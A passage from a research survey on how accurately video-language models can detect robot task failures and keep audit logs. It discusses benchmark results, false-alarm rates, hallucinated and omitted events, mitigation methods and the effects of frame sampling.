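The image format sometimes put the general model at a disadvantage. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single image made of many small frames and report an accuracy of 0.55 on real footage from the REFLECT project. Pacaud and colleagues gave it separate images and report 0.80 on footage from the same project. The two teams also prepared the questions differently, so the image format may not account for the whole gap. But the format also affected Pacaud and colleagues' own detector, whose accuracy on completed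 actions rose from 0.74 with combined images to 0.83 with separate ones.

More varied training data seems to be the best remedy so far. The model Guardian was built on scored 0.75 on one set of real footage before Guardian's training. Training it on simulated failures alone lowered the score to 0.66, while training it on both simulated and real footage raised it to 0.85. A company with a fixed robot, camera and set of tasks could reasonably train its own detector, as long as it retests the detector whenever any of these changes.

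### Newer models

The general models tested in FailBench are weaker than the best of late 2026. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) later tested some stronger models than FailBench did, and introduced a specialised detector, RoboJev-27B, trained on about 52,600 attempts.

The test has two main parts. One contains 268 attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in RoboJev's training data. The other contains 459 attempts from eight settings that the training left out, with different laboratories, robots and cameras. The scores are balanced accuracies:

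| Model | SO-101 | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Like the earlier specialists, RoboJev improved only on the familiar robot, where it scored seven points higher than its starting model. This happened even though its training penalized answers that strayed too far from the starting model's on some of the data.

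The general models also dropped by 14 to 18 points, even though nobody had adapted them to the SO-101, so unfamiliarity with the robot is probably not the main reason for their drop. The other footage may be harder, and its labels may be less reliable. FailBench, which appears to draw on the same collection, found no record that anyone had verified the labels. After removing ambiguous clips and reviewing the rest, it reports a score of 0.83 for Gemini 3 Flash on a sample of 120. The selections differ too much for a fair comparison, but newer models clearly haven't solved the problem.

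The newer models, GPT-6 and Claude, might do better with more frames and camera views. They received only four frames from one camera, while RoboJev and its starting model received ten, plus a final frame from any other camera. Four frames may be enough to show that a ring ended up on a peg, but they would easily miss a glass falling in 0.8 seconds. Chen did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so their accuracy on this task is unknown.

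A third part of the test used 200 videos shared by members of the public, one from each of 200 collections. For 65 of them, the person who labelled the videos could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. On the other 135, RoboJev and the general models in the table were right 93% to 94% of the time. An audit log would need to include unclear videos too, so the prompt should allow "can't tell" as an answer.

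A confidence value cannot fully replace that answer. On the SO-101, RoboJev's predicted probability of success differed from the true rate by about three percentage points on average. In the other settings the gap was about 15 points, and the predictions were often too low. Someone would have to use labelled footage from each new site to recalibrate the confidence values in a log.

Neither test covers all the kinds of robots that might need an audit. Every FailBench source shows an arm with a simple two-fingered gripper working at a tabletop, and only 98 of the attempts involve two arms. FailBench has no humanoids, mobile robots or hands with several fingers. It also leaves out cases where the robot carried out a bad plan correctly, and monitors that read a policy's internal signals. A home robot that walks between rooms would be much harder to judge from video, because its movement can block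 the camera's view or take it out of the frame.

### What 77% accuracy means in daily use

Suppose a company's robots make 10,000 attempts a day and 1% of them fail, as in the earlier example of rare failures. This time the model is right about 77% of the failures and 77% of the successes, which matches FailBench's best average:

| | Attempt failed (100) | Attempt succeeded (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
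| Model reports failure | 77 | 2,277 |
| Model reports success | 23 | 7,623 |

The model raises 2,354 alarms, of which 77 (about 3%) are for real failures. If the robots failed as often as those in FailBench, about 80% of the alarms would be for real failures.

Even at 93% accuracy on both failed and successful attempts, roughly what GPT-6 Astra achieved on the SO-101, the model would catch 93 failures but raise 693 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 77 failures, it could wrongly reject at most 77 of the 9,900 successes, or 0.8%, for half of its alarms to be real.

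Another model with the same balanced accuracy, but which tended to judge tasks successful, might catch 60% of the failures and accept 94% of the successes. It would raise 594 false alarms instead of 2,277, but it would miss 40 failures a day instead of 23. A company should decide which error is worse before it chooses a threshold. For broken glass in a family kitchen, missed failures are probably worse than false alarms.

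Even the 77% model could be worth using to choose which attempts people review. If each review takes two minutes, as it did for the RoboLineage operators, checking the model's alarms would take about 78 hours a day, compared with 333 hours for checking every attempt. Reviewers would spend about an hour per real failure found, instead of more than three.

The 23 missed failures would be much harder to find, because they would be scattered among the 7,646 attempts the model had accepted. A reviewer who spent ten hours a day checking 300 of those attempts at random would find, on average, about one missed failure a day.

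## How often does the log describe events that did not happen?

Models invent or distort events often enough that an auditor should not rely on an unchecked entry. In a test from October 2026, annotators had to correct between 27% and 46% of the summaries of short clips, depending on which of six models wrote them. About a third of the models' descriptions misstated something visible. The clips were general footage, with no set dedicated to robots, so the rate for a robot's log could be higher or lower.

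### Four kinds of false entry

The harm a false entry does depends on what the model got wrong. In the kitchen example, the log could go wrong in these ways:

| Error | False entry | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | Robot sweeps up the broken glass | The family thinks the floor is safe |
| Wrong actor or object | Child's elbow strikes the glass | The wrong party gets the blame |
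| Invented intent or cause | Robot pushes the glass aside to make room | An accident looks deliberate |
| Camera movement read as movement in the scene | Glass slides along the table, when in fact the robot's head camera turned | The auditor looks for a push that never happened |

Camera errors are mostly a risk with the robot's own cameras, which move with the robot. A camera fixed to the kitchen wall would avoid most of them.

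*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) defines an object hallucination as an object that a caption names but that isn't in the video, and an action hallucination as a verb for an action that isn't there. These definitions are easy to apply, but they would miss the wrong actor in the table, so an auditor has to check the entry as a whole. If the child was in the kitchen, then the child, the elbow and the glass were all in the video, and something did strike the glass, so each word is correct on its own.

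### What annotators corrected

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called CaptionBench, which uses 196 clips with a median length of ten seconds. The clips include 107 from stock footage, 35 of household activities filmed in first person, and 54 internal uploads with no recorded source. Each model wrote a one-paragraph summary of each clip and a timeline of about four windows. Annotators then watched the clip, corrected every material error, labelled what was wrong, and left accurate wording alone.

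They accepted between 69.8% and 72.7% of the summaries by Qwen3.8-Max, Muse Spark 1.2, Kimi K3 and Seed 2.1 Turbo exactly as written. The differences among those four are within statistical noise. They accepted 58.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's summaries and 54.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Each provider chose how many frames to use, and Gemini received the fewest tokens per second of video. That may have lowered its acceptance rate, although Muse Spark was among the top four with only about a third more tokens per second.

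The next table shows how many of the 1,144 descriptions have at least one error of each type. The annotators judged segmentation once per description and the other error types separately for each window.

| Error | What it covers | All models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Wrong person, object, action, attribute, number or place | 33.9% | 24.9–46.4% |
| Important omission | A central event is missing | 17.9% | 13.9–23.9% |
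| Segmentation | Merged events, needless boundaries or misplaced times | 13.4% | 6.8–18.1% |
| Camera or shot | Camera movement, cuts or reflections read as events | 12.8% | 10.9–14.9% |
| Unsupported inference | Intent, emotion, identity or cause that the footage doesn't support | 4.9% | 3.6–6.8% |
| Temporal order | Wrong order, duration or repetition | 1.0% | 0.0–2.1% |

The 33.9% includes factual errors such as wrong colours, so it is not the rate of invented events. It is also a minimum for factual errors, because annotators labelled errors only in text they rejected. One person corrected each description and a reviewer who could see the corrections checked it, so the test doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree.

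Models with similar acceptance rates can make very different kinds of errors. Qwen3.8-27B made the most factual errors and the fewest segmentation errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most omissions and segmentation errors. Gemini also wrote the shortest descriptions, but 30.3% of them contained a factual error. Across the six models, omitting more was not associated with inventing less.

Household scenes, the footage closest to the kitchen example, were the hardest category. Annotators accepted 54.5% of the summaries for these clips, compared with 72.6% for clips of people and their activities.

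They rejected about 29% of the timeline windows, which had a median length of 3.5 seconds. An hour of equally eventful footage would fill about 1,000 such windows, and about 300 would need correcting, though most robot footage is less eventful. About a third of the rejected summaries needed changes to fewer than six words, but even a one-word correction can matter, such as changing "robot" to "child".

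### How one misreading spreads

A log can have a correct summary and still contain false entries. For 35.1% of the summaries that annotators accepted, the same annotator rejected at least one window in the accompanying timeline. The share ranged from 28.7% for Qwen3.8-27B to 42.5% for Muse Spark 1.2. An auditor who read only a summary of the robot's day could miss many false entries.

Camera errors were especially easy to overlook. Annotators recorded them in 2.7% of descriptions when they read the summary and in 12.8% when they read window by window. Part of the gap arises because the model must fill in a camera field for each window of the timeline but can leave the camera out of the summary.

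False entries also come in groups. In one clip, the camera moved forward over small dark balls on a white surface. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the camera as still and then as turning to the right. It described the balls as rolling towards the viewer, which is what their outward drift in the image would have meant if the camera had been still, but they were rolling away. The annotator rejected all three windows.

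Annotators rejected every window in 34 of the 250 timelines that had exactly four windows. Khedia and colleagues would have expected about four such timelines if windows failed independently. A misreading in one window may have spread to others, but difficult clips and strict annotators could also produce clusters, so nobody knows how much of the excess comes from spreading. Either way, an auditor who finds a false entry should check the entries around it.

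Gemini 3.1 Pro made a worse mistake with a household clip of a person wiping a tiled wall, with a cloth in one hand and a green bottle in the other. It described the two hands as two people squeezing and twisting the cloth together, and left out the wiping. The annotator had to change 58 of the summary's 77 words. A model could make the same mistake with a two-armed robot by attributing one arm to the robot and the other to a person. The log would then include a person who was never there, whom an auditor could take for a witness or a culprit.

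### Why models describe things that did not happen

A language model learns from its training data which events usually go together, so it can fill in a familiar sequence that the footage doesn't show. Its tendency to produce a coherent story can add to these errors, and so can misleading text supplied with the video.

*VERHallu* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clips of Mr. Bean, a comedy character who does ordinary things in very odd ways. Annotators wrote questions about why he did something or what happened next, with wrong answers that would seem plausible to someone who had read only the question or had only a rough idea of the scene. Most of the 14 open models tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered fewer than 40% of these questions correctly. The models are small and Mr. Bean is an extreme case, but accidents also depart from the usual sequence of events.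 A model that relies on what usually happens is therefore most likely to be wrong at the moments an auditor cares about.

Models also associate places with actions. For *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated about 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos in which the background stayed nearly the same but something in the foreground changed. For example, a woman might choose a dress in one video and fold it in the other. The test used sets of yes-or-no questions, and a set counted as correct only if every answer in it was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% and people scored 74%. The videos are artificial and Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representations of the two videos in a pair largely overlapped, which suggests that the model captured the setting better than the action. In a kitchen, such a model might write "puts the glass on the table" because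 that is what usually happens there.

Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, found that accuracy rose as models received more frames, but fell beyond a certain number. They suggest that accuracy fell because the models had been trained on fewer frames. Sending every frame may therefore not help.

A model can also receive enough frames but make little use of most of them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSight*, found that when a model hallucinated, its attention tended to be concentrated on a single frame or on a stretch where little changed. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write ten descriptions and scored the results on a captioning test. Choosing a description at random scored 41.2, while choosing the one with the most evenly spread attention scored about 50. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations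 in Video Large Language Models* (2026) targets the same problem by weakening the influence of the dominant frame.

Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) report in *Beneath the Scores* that wrong frames lower accuracy more than missing ones. They asked three open video systems 2,522 questions about long videos and gave them the ten seconds or so that held the answer. Removing three-quarters of the frames from that stretch lowered accuracy only slightly, while replacing them with frames from elsewhere in the same video lowered it more. Loading the wrong frames is a risk for a system that chooses which moments to load, but a log made window by window mostly avoids it. Missing frames would probably matter more for a brief event, such as a glass falling in 0.8 seconds.

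### Good scores do not mean few hallucinations

Two benchmarks appear often in this research. EventHallusion uses 400 videos to test whether a model reports events because they are likely rather than because they happened. VideoHallucer has 1,800 questions in pairs, one about something in the video and one about something that isn't. A model gets full credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly.

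*VADER* (2026) reports a score of 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B on EventHallusion. Scores depend heavily on the test's format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.4% when Sun and colleagues used only the yes-or-no questions, but 49.2% in Cai, Yuan and colleagues' *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026), which also counted written descriptions. An auditor can fairly compare two models only if both scores come from the same version of the test.

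Gong and colleagues compared VideoHallucer scores with CG-Bench, a test of questions about long videos. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

| System | CG-Bench | VideoHallucer: real content | VideoHallucer: invented content | VideoHallucer: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 40.2 | 88.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
| VideoMind-7B | 38.4 | 76.3 | 64.6 | 46.8 |
| Video-R1 | 35.3 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
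| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2 | 74.6 | 68.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.4 | 76.4 | 64.3 | 46.6 |

EVA, an agent that searches a video for relevant moments, scored highest on CG-Bench and was the best at confirming real content, but it was the worst at rejecting invented content. A system that tends to answer "yes" would show this pattern, and it would look impressive in a demonstration, where people mostly ask about things that happened. Results from five small open systems can't establish a general rule, but they show that a high score on ordinary video questions is no evidence of a truthful log.

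Using an automatic checker, Gong and colleagues found that 42% to 65% of correct answers on one benchmark had too little visual evidence to support them. The checker used only a sample of frames, and it flagged nearly everything on another benchmark, so the true share may be lower. Auditors still have reason to open the evidence frames even when an entry seems right.

Newer models do better. In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) wrote 2,000 pairs of statements about everyday videos, most of them about 50 seconds long. The statements in each pair differ in one detail, and only one statement is true. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 98% of the true statements and rejected 85% of the false ones. GPT-5 rejected 93% of the false statements, but also 16% of the true ones.

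Most of the models scored at least 17 points lower on actions, the order of events and camera movement than on objects and their properties. Gemini 3 Flash judged both statements correctly in 84% of all pairs, but in only 56% of pairs in which a caption named the wrong action. The same error in a robot's log would turn "brushes past the glass" into "strikes the glass".

Judging a ready-made statement is also easier than writing a log from scratch. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models hallucinate more in open descriptions than in multiple-choice tests, so these scores probably overstate how accurately a model would keep an audit log. *EGOILLUSION* (2025) tests models on first-person video of people handling objects, which is closer to a robot's own view, and includes questions about sound.

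### What mitigation gains and costs

Many proposed remedies use contrastive decoding. The model processes the original video and a degraded copy, for example one with noise or fewer frames. Words that stay just as likely when the video is degraded probably come from habit, so the method lowers their scores:

- Adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the original − α × score with the degraded copy

α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 1 and the model is choosing the next word after "the forearm". With the original video, "passes" scores 2.0 and "strikes" scores 1.8, so the model would write "passes". With the degraded copy, "passes" scores 1.9 but "strikes" falls to 0.6. The adjusted scores are 2.1 for "passes" and 3.0 for "strikes", so the model writes "strikes". The method can also introduce errors, because it penalizes correct words that are obvious even in the degraded copy.

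Sun and colleagues compared several remedies on VRIPT-HAL, a test of free descriptions. TCD removes frames from the degraded copy and VCD adds noise to it. DINO-HEAL gives more weight to the prominent parts of each frame. SmartSight, their own method, keeps the draft with the most evenly spread attention. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
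| None | 75.0 | 35.6 | 47.9 |
| TCD | 76.2 | 33.4 | 45.8 |
| DINO-HEAL | 75.9 | 35.0 | 47.3 |
| VCD | 75.4 | 36.0 | 48.7 |
| SmartSight | 73.8 | 38.5 | 50.0 |

Without any remedy, about a quarter of what the model described did not match the human reference, and it left out nearly two-thirds of what the reference contained. TCD made the descriptions slightly more accurate but less complete. SmartSight had the best F1, which is why Sun and colleagues present it as reducing hallucination. Its F1 rose because the model described more of what was in the reference, but precision fell, as it did with the other two models in the comparison. The test has only 122 videos, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

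Remedies can also harm other abilities. In Cai and colleagues' tests, MotionCD, which uses a reversed copy of the video, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's EventHallusion score from 49.2% to 52.7% but lowered its VideoHallucer score from 52.0% to 44.4% and its score on a general video test from 53.5% to 46.5%. Cai and colleagues' own method makes the degraded copy inside the model, by altering the internal representation of the video until the model attends less to the images. This method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 3.1 points on EventHallusion and by about one point on each of the other two tests. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's EventHallusion score by 19 points but slightly lowered its VideoHallucer score.

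*VADER*, which also adjusts attention, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on EventHallusion from 65% to 71%, which still leaves more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The gain on another hallucination benchmark was only about two points.

Switching to a larger model may help more than adding one of these remedies. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to the 32-billion-parameter version raised F1 on VRIPT-HAL from 47.9 to 59.1, a far larger gain than any remedy in the table achieved. Adding VCD to the larger model lowered its F1 to 57.2. Contrastive methods such as VCD also take more computing time, because the model has to process two versions of the input for every word. They also need access to the model's internal scores, which commercial services usually don't provide in full.

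An easier remedy is to change the prompt. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) uses one that limits captions of robot videos to visible events and forbids guesses about intent, success or anything off screen. It also names the robot and states that it has two arms, which might prevent another caption from describing two hands as two people. A prompt like this should mainly reduce invented intent. It can't help much when the model misreads the image, since the model would then describe its mistake as a visible event.

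Another option is to leave the text unchanged and mark the doubtful words. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) introduces 1,167 pairs of videos and captions in which annotators marked the unsupported words. A model trained to find such words did substantially better than models without that training. An auditor would find it more useful to see "child's elbow" highlighted than to see a low score for the whole entry.

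### Why word overlap cannot certify a log

A company might hope to certify its logs with an automatic score. Common scores compare the model's text with a human-written reference. BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of up to four words, and CIDEr gives more weight to unusual sequences.

Khedia and colleagues tested whether such scores could separate the summaries that annotators accepted from those they rejected. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted summary scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, which is 0.5 for random scores. BLEU-4 reached 0.510 and a score modelled on CIDEr reached 0.528. Summary length did about as well, at 0.524.

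A summary can share most of its words with a correct reference and still be false. Suppose the reference for a kitchen accident is "the robot's forearm strikes the glass, which falls and breaks". If the model writes "child's" instead of "robot's", only one word changes, but the summary wrongly blames a child. "A tumbler shatters after the machine knocks it down" is correct but shares almost no words with the reference. In CaptionBench, the corrected summaries kept a median of 93.5% of the model's own words, so a false summary usually has nearly the same wording as the true one.

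Overlap scores can also mislead someone choosing a model. Qwen3.8-27B ranked third of six on BLEU-4, although annotators accepted fewer of its summaries than of any other model's. Part of its advantage on BLEU-4 came from the references, which included text by Qwen3.8-Max, a closely related model.

Some methods score a text against the video directly, without a reference. They convert both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent content, and measure how similar the lists are. Chen and colleagues tested two such methods, PAC-S and EMScore, on their pairs of statements. PAC-S accepted 48% of the true statements and 43% of the false ones. It classified both statements correctly in only 7% of pairs, and EMScore did no better, although random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. Two statements that differ in one detail get nearly the same score, so these methods usually accept both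 or reject both. When the false statement reversed the order of two events, neither method classified any pair correctly.

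## Which events does the log miss?

A log is most likely to miss brief events that leave nothing behind, such as a forearm brushing a child's hand. An event can go missing for three reasons, each with a different remedy:

| Cause | In the kitchen | How an auditor can tell | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera did not show the event | The robot's back hides the glass | The event isn't visible in the recording | Another camera, a microphone or the robot's own sensors |
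| No sampled frame caught it | The glass falls between two frames | The recording shows it, but the sampled frames don't | More frames |
| The model left it out | The frames show the glass falling, but the log mentions only the plate | The sampled frames show it | A better model or prompt |

To tell the second cause from the third, an auditor needs the original recording and a list of the frames that the model received.

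### Events the camera did not show

Published miss rates mostly leave out events that are hard to see, because researchers tend to discard that footage. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of events that typically last about half a second, excludes heavily obscured videos. So does *FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of failures in simulated household tasks. A camera in a real kitchen will often have a worse view, so its log will probably miss more events than models miss in these tests.

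Sound can reveal an event outside the camera's view, such as a glass breaking behind the robot. But a microphone helps only if the model uses the audio. According to *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (2026), existing open models missed nearly 90% of sound events with no visible evidence. A separate program that labels sounds, like the one in REFLECT, might be a safer choice.

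### Events between the frames

If frames come at regular intervals and an event can start at any moment, simple arithmetic gives the chance that at least one frame falls within it:

- Chance of capture = length of the event / time between frames, up to 100%

At one frame per second, a contact lasting 0.3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in a frame. If 32 frames are spread evenly over a minute, they are 1.875 seconds apart, and the chance falls to 0.3 / 1.875 = 16%.

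| Sampling | At least one frame of a 0.3 s contact | At least two frames of it | At least one frame of the 0.8 s glass accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames per minute | 16% | 0% | 43% |
| 1 frame per second | 30% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 frames per second | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 frames per second | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 frames per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The column for two frames matters because a single image of an arm beside a glass rarely proves that they touched.

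Slow sampling can still reveal a habit. If a robot bumps into things ten times a day for 0.3 seconds each, sampling one frame per second will catch about three of the bumps on average and has only a 3% chance of missing all ten. But it will probably miss any particular bump, which is a problem if someone needs to investigate it.

Moment-Video gives similar results for real footage. Reviewers examined the frames that five models received for 300 questions, which depended on 609 brief events. The frames clearly showed 42% to 44% of the events at one frame per second and 90% to 97% at eight. At one frame per second, there is a 54% chance that a frame falls within an event of the median length, 0.54 seconds. The measured share is lower, probably because a frame can fall within an event without showing it clearly.

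A model may see fewer frames per second than the stated rate, because many models accept only a limited number of frames. In the test at eight frames per second, most of the models that take separate images received at most 128 frames, which covers only 16 seconds at that rate. Spread over three minutes, 128 frames are 1.4 seconds apart. Splitting the recording into short windows avoids this problem.

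Sampling slowly and raising the frame rate when something happens would take less compute. *FastBench* (2026) tried this with live video of fast events by letting the model request a higher frame rate. The gains over slow, even sampling were only 5.4% and 1.5%, well below what the model achieved when it was pointed to the right moments. A model has to detect signs of an event before it can request more frames. In Moment-Video, with 64 frames per video, even spacing captured 582 of the 609 events, while two programs that pick out relevant frames captured between 559 and 567.

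The model has more chances to notice an event that leaves a lasting trace, such as glass breaking on the floor, than one that may leave none, such as a bump against a child's hand. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 2,190 simple animations and had Gemini 3.6 Flash list every event with its time, using one frame per second. The model recovered 48% of changes that stayed visible until the next change, 32% of a ball's bounces off a wall and only 14% of blinks. This ranking fits the explanation, though the three kinds of animation also differed in other ways. Some of the animations had up to four events per second, far too many for that frame rate, so a kitchen log should do better.

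### Events in the frames but not in the log

Even when the frames show an event clearly, models often fail to report it correctly. The Moment-Video reviewers separated the questions for which the frames contained enough evidence from those for which they contained none:

| Model | Correct with enough evidence (8 frames per second) | Correct with no evidence (1 frame per second) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6% | 23.2% |
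| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 21.2% | 20.5% |

People who watched the videos correctly answered 84% of a sample of the questions. The two columns cover different sets of questions, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of how much the evidence helped. Many questions require a count, so a model that detects three of four events gets no credit. But each question specifies what to look for, which makes the test easier than writing a log.

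Scores were also low on the 121 clips of manual assembly and industrial machinery, the footage closest to robot work. Seed 2.0 Pro, the best model overall, answered 41% of those questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 20% correctly at the higher frame rate. People correctly answered 92.5% of a sample of questions. On the 21 videos longer than three minutes, Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got one question right.

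### The pull towards a coherent story

The tendency that leads models to invent familiar events may also lead them to omit unexpected ones. After "the robot reaches for a plate", the continuation "and picks it up" is far more likely than "and knocks a glass off the table". The accident can appear in the log only if the images affect the model's output enough to overcome that difference.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, tested this by inserting a clip from one video into another. They started with 1,000 videos of everyday activities. For each, they chose a very similar clip, a moderately similar one and a dissimilar one, and inserted each at the start, in the middle or at the end. This produced nine versions of every video, or 9,000 in total, with an average length of over three minutes. Each model described the videos, and a language model compared the descriptions with a list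 of the events. These are some of the results:

| Model | Inserted events omitted | Original events omitted | Described events that were hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34% | 39% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44% | 48% | 28% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 86% | 78% | 52% |

Ten of the 13 open models omitted more of the inserted events than GPT-4o did. One omission makes a description incomplete, so the share of incomplete descriptions was higher than the share of omitted events. Gemini omitted at least one event in 57% of its descriptions, and GPT-4o did so in 86%.

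These omissions are well documented, but the explanation for them is less certain. Gemini and GPT-4o omitted inserted events more often than original ones, as the explanation predicts, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B omitted original events more often. Lee and colleagues also tested three older open models on the inserted clip, both alone and within the longer video. In the longer video, the omission rate rose from 68% to 83% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, from 81% to 91% for Video-LLaVA, and only from 56% to 58% for LLaVA-OneVision. However, the models received eight frames of the clip alone and only one within the longer video, which could account for much of the rise.

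LLaVA-OneVision also ignored inserted clips more often when they resembled the rest of the video, whereas a preference for a coherent story should mainly make a model ignore clips that don't fit. The log might therefore miss an accident because it is unexpected, or because a forearm knocking a glass looks much like a forearm reaching past one. Lee and colleagues worry about the first kind of miss, such as a self-driving system overlooking a wild animal on the road because the animal breaks the expected flow of traffic.

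Each inserted clip lasted at least an eighth as long as the video it went into, so most were far longer than a collision, which makes the test easier than finding a real accident. But the models tested are several generations old, and newer ones probably leave out less. *AVSCap* (2026) reports a manual analysis of errors in 200 cases, in which weaker open models mostly made omissions, while Gemini 3 Flash made fewer complete omissions and more errors of detail. Recent models also left out central events in CaptionBench. *EVA-Cap* (2026), which trains a model to describe events in video with sound, reports a miss rate of 17.6% on general clips, the lowest in its comparison, which suggests that a log could lack about one event in six even with one of the better recent models.

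### Dropped objects and failed grasps

FAER is closer to a household robot's work. Song and colleagues simulated 3,323 episodes of tasks such as putting groceries in the fridge. In each, the agent drops an object, fails to grasp one or looks for one in the wrong place. They asked 16 VLMs whether anything unexpected had happened, giving most of them the instruction, the agent's recent actions and four frames of the latest event. About half of the test cases contained no failure.

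| Model | Recall: share of failures detected | Precision: share of reported failures that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.3% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.5% | 72.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 4.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2% | 100% |

Most models missed more than half of the failures. Every failure Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported was real, but it almost never reported one. Llama had the opposite problem and reported failures almost everywhere. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash were more balanced, but they missed 28% and 33% of the failures, even though they were asked to look for something unexpected.

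Failed grasps were the hardest to detect. GPT-4o's accuracy was 61% on these, compared with 74% on dropped objects and 76% on failed searches. Unlike a dropped object, which ends up on the floor, a failed grasp leaves everything where it was. Language models given the simulator's written description of the scene instead of images scored 45% to 51% on failed grasps, no better than guessing. A failed grasp can therefore be detected only if the log records the attempt itself.

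Training can make a model more likely to report failures. After Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 of their examples, its recall rose from 0.2% to 65%, with a precision of 79%, so the images must often have contained enough evidence. But the training and test cases came from the same simulator, and specialised failure detectors have often lost their advantage on unfamiliar footage.

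### An empty log contains no hallucinations

A model can avoid every hallucination by writing nothing, so an auditor needs separate scores for false and missing content. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) provides both, using 500 videos, averaging 26 seconds, with detailed human descriptions. A language model checks each sentence of a VLM's description against the human one, and unsupported sentences raise the hallucination score. It also checks each human sentence against the VLM's description, and unmatched sentences raise the omission score. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and actions described in the wrong order raise them too.

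Most of the 23 models omitted more than they hallucinated. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination score (the best, at 41), but its omission score was about 60. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 45 for hallucination but 85 for omission, so a buyer who looked only at hallucinations would have thought the two models almost equal. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA model "plays it safe" by leaving out anything uncertain.

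These omission scores overstate the problem for an audit, because the human descriptions average 477 words and include many visual details that an auditor wouldn't need. The scores are more useful for comparing models or settings. For example, all the models tested with different numbers of frames omitted less when given more frames, but some did not hallucinate less.

Cutting computing costs can increase omissions without an obvious warning. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) reports ARGUS scores for a model that kept only 10% of its visual tokens. The omission score rose from 73 to between 76 and 81, depending on which of four methods was used to choose the tokens, and the hallucination score fell slightly with three of them. A company that tested only for hallucinations might conclude that the cheaper set-up was better.

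The choice of prompt involves a similar trade-off. In the bouncing-ball animations, Baskar and colleagues found that asking the model to reason step by step raised the share of bounces it detected from 32% to 49%, but the model then listed about twice as many bounces as had happened. When they had it verify its answer over several turns, the share it detected fell below 10%. This is another reason to keep any entries that a self-check removes.

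### Why missed events are harder to find

Missed events are harder to find than hallucinated ones because they leave no log entry to check against evidence frames. Suppose an eight-hour recording produces 400 entries, and a reviewer needs ten seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes 67 minutes and should expose most of the hallucinations. To find the missed events, the reviewer would have to watch all eight hours. Watching one hour chosen at random would give only a one-in-eight chance of covering any particular accident.

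A log can have the correct total even when its entries are wrong. When Baskar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash four frames per second instead of one, it counted the bounces correctly in 29% of the animations, up from 20%. An auditor who compared only the totals would have seen an improvement, but the times the model listed matched only 3% of the bounces, down from 32%. Some of the unmatched bounces may have been listed at the wrong time rather than left out.

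Reviewing entries can also make a log more convincing without making it more complete. When a reviewer deletes a hallucinated entry, the log's precision rises but its recall stays the same. If a company then trains its model on these corrections, the model may learn to write fewer entries, because reviewers penalize false entries but never see missing ones.

People usually discover that the log missed an event through other evidence, such as broken glass on the floor or a bruise on a child's arm. Near misses seldom leave evidence, so a company that counts only discovered omissions will underestimate its miss rate, especially for events that could have warned it of an injury. Tests with planted events avoid this bias because the tester knows how many events the log should contain.

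## How accurately does a model date events, and can it flag danger in time?

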